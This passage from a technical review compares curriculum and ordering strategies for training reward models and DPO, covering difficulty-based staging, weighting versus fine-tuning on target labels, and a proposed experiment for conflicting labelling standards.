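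This experiment removes the broad stage instead of moving it, so it can't show that broad data has to come first. It also doesn't involve conflicting standards. Learning to recognise a writer doesn't teach the reward model which writer is better, so training on the human rankings had no earlier preference to override. Pretraining on Reddit votes does involve a conflict, because Reddit users like jokes, for example, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers disliked them.

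### Easy pairs before hard ones

Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies it to image generators. A reward model ranks the images, and training starts with pairs that are far apart in the ranking. Closer pairs are added later, except those too close to tell apart. The earlier pairs stay in the training set, which should limit forgetting.

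Lin and colleagues tested the idea on reward models. They made easy pairs by prompting a language model to write one good response and one bad one. For hard pairs, they sampled two responses without this guidance and had an AI model choose between them. For medium pairs, they combined a guided response with an unguided one. They trained the reward models on this data in four stages, then used each reward model to train a chatbot. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the chatbot more helpful than the model it started from. The last column is for reward models trained in the usual way on hard pairs alone.

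| Starting model | Hard to easy | Stages in random order | Easy to hard | Hard pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 81% | 85% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 87% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91% | 91% | 97% | 93% |

Going from easy to hard gave the best results for every model. But the random baseline shuffles the four stages, not the individual pairs, so the model still sees one kind of pair at a time. This baseline did slightly worse than ordinary training on hard pairs alone. Training in stages may therefore do some harm when the order is poor, and the easy-to-hard order may do better partly because it avoids that harm. Training on the same pairs, fully shuffled, would show how much of its advantage comes from this.

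The stages also differ in more than difficulty. The hard pairs contain responses that the language model wrote without guidance. These most resemble the responses the reward model will score during reinforcement learning, so the easy-to-hard order also moved from broad data to target data. The reversed order, which went from noisy labels to clean ones, did worst or tied for worst. This is weak evidence against finishing with clean labels, because the clean pairs were also the most artificial.

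Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, used a better control, which assigned pairs to the stages at random. They measured difficulty both by how close the two responses were in quality and by how complex the prompt was. To estimate complexity, they sampled ten responses to the prompt and measured how much their perplexity varied. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model.) The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, for language models trained with DPO.

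| Order of training | UltraFeedback (AI labels) | OpenAssistant (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.2% | 30.5% |
| Random stages | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Simple prompts first | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Clear preferences first | 38.5% | 33.2% |
| Both measures combined | 41.2% | 35.8% |

The stages alone didn't help, so the improvement seems to come from the order. Most of the improvement came from starting with clear preferences. The standard deviation between runs was about one point, so the gain from simple prompts is too small to trust on its own. Li and colleagues also mixed some pairs from the previous stage into each new one. On UltraFeedback, adding one old pair for every five new ones raised the win rate from 39.8% to 41.2%, and adding more didn't raise it further.

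Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, likewise found that DPO worked better with pairs sorted from easy to hard than with pairs in random order. For pairs with nearly equal ratings, training the language model to imitate the preferred response worked better than using the DPO loss. This method doesn't work for reward models, which score responses but don't write them.

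These curricula could work poorly on a mixture of datasets, because the gap between two ratings, which Pang and colleagues use to define difficulty, also depends on how annotators use the rating scale. For example, sorting all of HelpSteer3 by stated preference strength would put many labels from Translated's more hesitant annotators at the end, where they could have the most influence when labels conflict. Sorting pairs within each source and advancing through the sources together would avoid this.

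Meta also used a curriculum for Llama 2, but applied it to collecting labels. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to write fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The labels arrived in weekly batches, and Meta used them to train better chatbots, which wrote responses for later batches. This kept the reward model's data close to what the current chatbot produced.

Reward models trained after later batches learned from more labels, harder prompts and responses from newer chatbots, so any of these could have caused an improvement. To test training order, Meta would have had to train on the same finished dataset in different orders. Touvron and colleagues don't report such a test.

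### Fine-tuning or weighting with the same labels

A developer with a small target dataset can save it for the end of training or use its labels to set the weights of the other training pairs, as in the method that Driss and colleagues developed. They compared the two uses with 33,000 Arena votes and up to 6,796 target pairs on science, maths and coding. They tested four amounts of target data, from a quarter of the pairs to all of them. With each amount, they tried training on all the available target pairs, using them all to set weights, and using 250 to set weights while training on the rest.

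The split gave the lowest loss on new pairs at every budget. It took only 250 pairs away from training, about 15% of the smallest budget and less than 4% of the largest. Driss and colleagues describe the alternative as fine-tuning after training on the Arena votes, but they label it "ordinary training" in their chart, so it's unclear whether the target pairs came last or were mixed in. If they were mixed in, the experiment doesn't show that the split beats fine-tuning. Setting weights also takes more computation.

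Driss and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can fail to remove a bias learned from the larger pool. In their example, the correct label depends only on a feature $x_1$. Half of the pool's labels are correct. The rest are too high by $\delta$ when another feature, $x_2$, is positive, and too low by $\delta$ when it is negative. A model fitted to the pool therefore learns a coefficient of about $0.4\delta$ for $x_2$, although the correct value is zero. More pool data reduces the uncertainty in this estimate but doesn't correct it.

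The developer then fine-tunes on $n'$ correct target labels. The share of the wrong coefficient that remains is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n'}$$

where $\lambda$ is the total variance of a large number of weak, irrelevant features that the model can also use. If $\lambda$ is 50 and there are 50 target labels, about half of the bias remains. By adjusting the weak features as well, the model can fit every target label perfectly without fully correcting the coefficient for $x_2$, and then it has nothing left to learn from. In the earlier example of a single estimate, changing that estimate was the only way to fit the target labels. A large model has many other ways, including memorising them.

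The target labels are more useful here for choosing which pool examples to train on than for fine-tuning. There only need to be enough of them to identify a good subset, because the model can learn the rest from the correct examples in that subset. As the pool grows, the error of a model trained on the best subset falls to zero, but some error remains after fine-tuning.

The proof makes assumptions that favour choosing a subset. It covers linear regression with more features than examples, and it keeps the number of target labels fixed while the pool grows. It also assumes a perfect search through every subset of a given size, which is impossible in practice, and enough correct labels in the pool to fill such a subset. With 1,000 target labels instead of 50, fine-tuning would leave only about 5% of the wrong coefficient. So the result is a reason to try weighting when target labels are scarce,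 but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a real reward model leaves a large bias.

### Sources with conflicting standards

No published experiment seems to train one reward model on the same conflicting sources in different orders. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest, but it orders the training of robots against many separate reward models, one for each simulated user. Each model represents a preference, such as a preferred running speed. Some of these rewards are hard for an untrained robot to learn from, so the method starts with users whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

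At each stage, the method tests every saved version of the robot on every user's reward model. It then picks the worst-served user among those whom some version already serves tolerably well, and trains further from that user's favourite version. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times as high as with the strongest alternative, and taking the users in random order worked less well. But the method keeps every version and gives each user their favourite, so training for one user never undoes the training for an earlier one. A developer who needs a single reward model can't keep separate versions for different users.

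A direct test would use two labelling standards, X and Y, with Y as the target. Ideally, annotators would label the same pairs under both, so that the model can't tell the sources apart. The comparison needs at least these training runs:

| Training run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| All labels shuffled | The result without any ordering |
| X, then Y | How far the target labels overrule the earlier ones |
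| Y, then X | How much of the target standard the model forgets |
| X, then Y mixed with some X | Whether repeating old labels limits forgetting |
| All labels shuffled, with more weight on Y | Whether ordering does anything that weighting can't |

Every run should use the same pairs, the same total number of steps and several random seeds. The staged runs should be tried both with a step size that shrinks throughout training and with one that resets at each stage, since the step size can matter as much as the order. After each stage, the developer should measure pair accuracy and probability calibration on new pairs, separately for pairs where the standards agree and pairs where they conflict. If training on X and then Y does no better than training on shuffled data with a well-chosen weight on Y, the developer can shuffle the data and set the weight directly.
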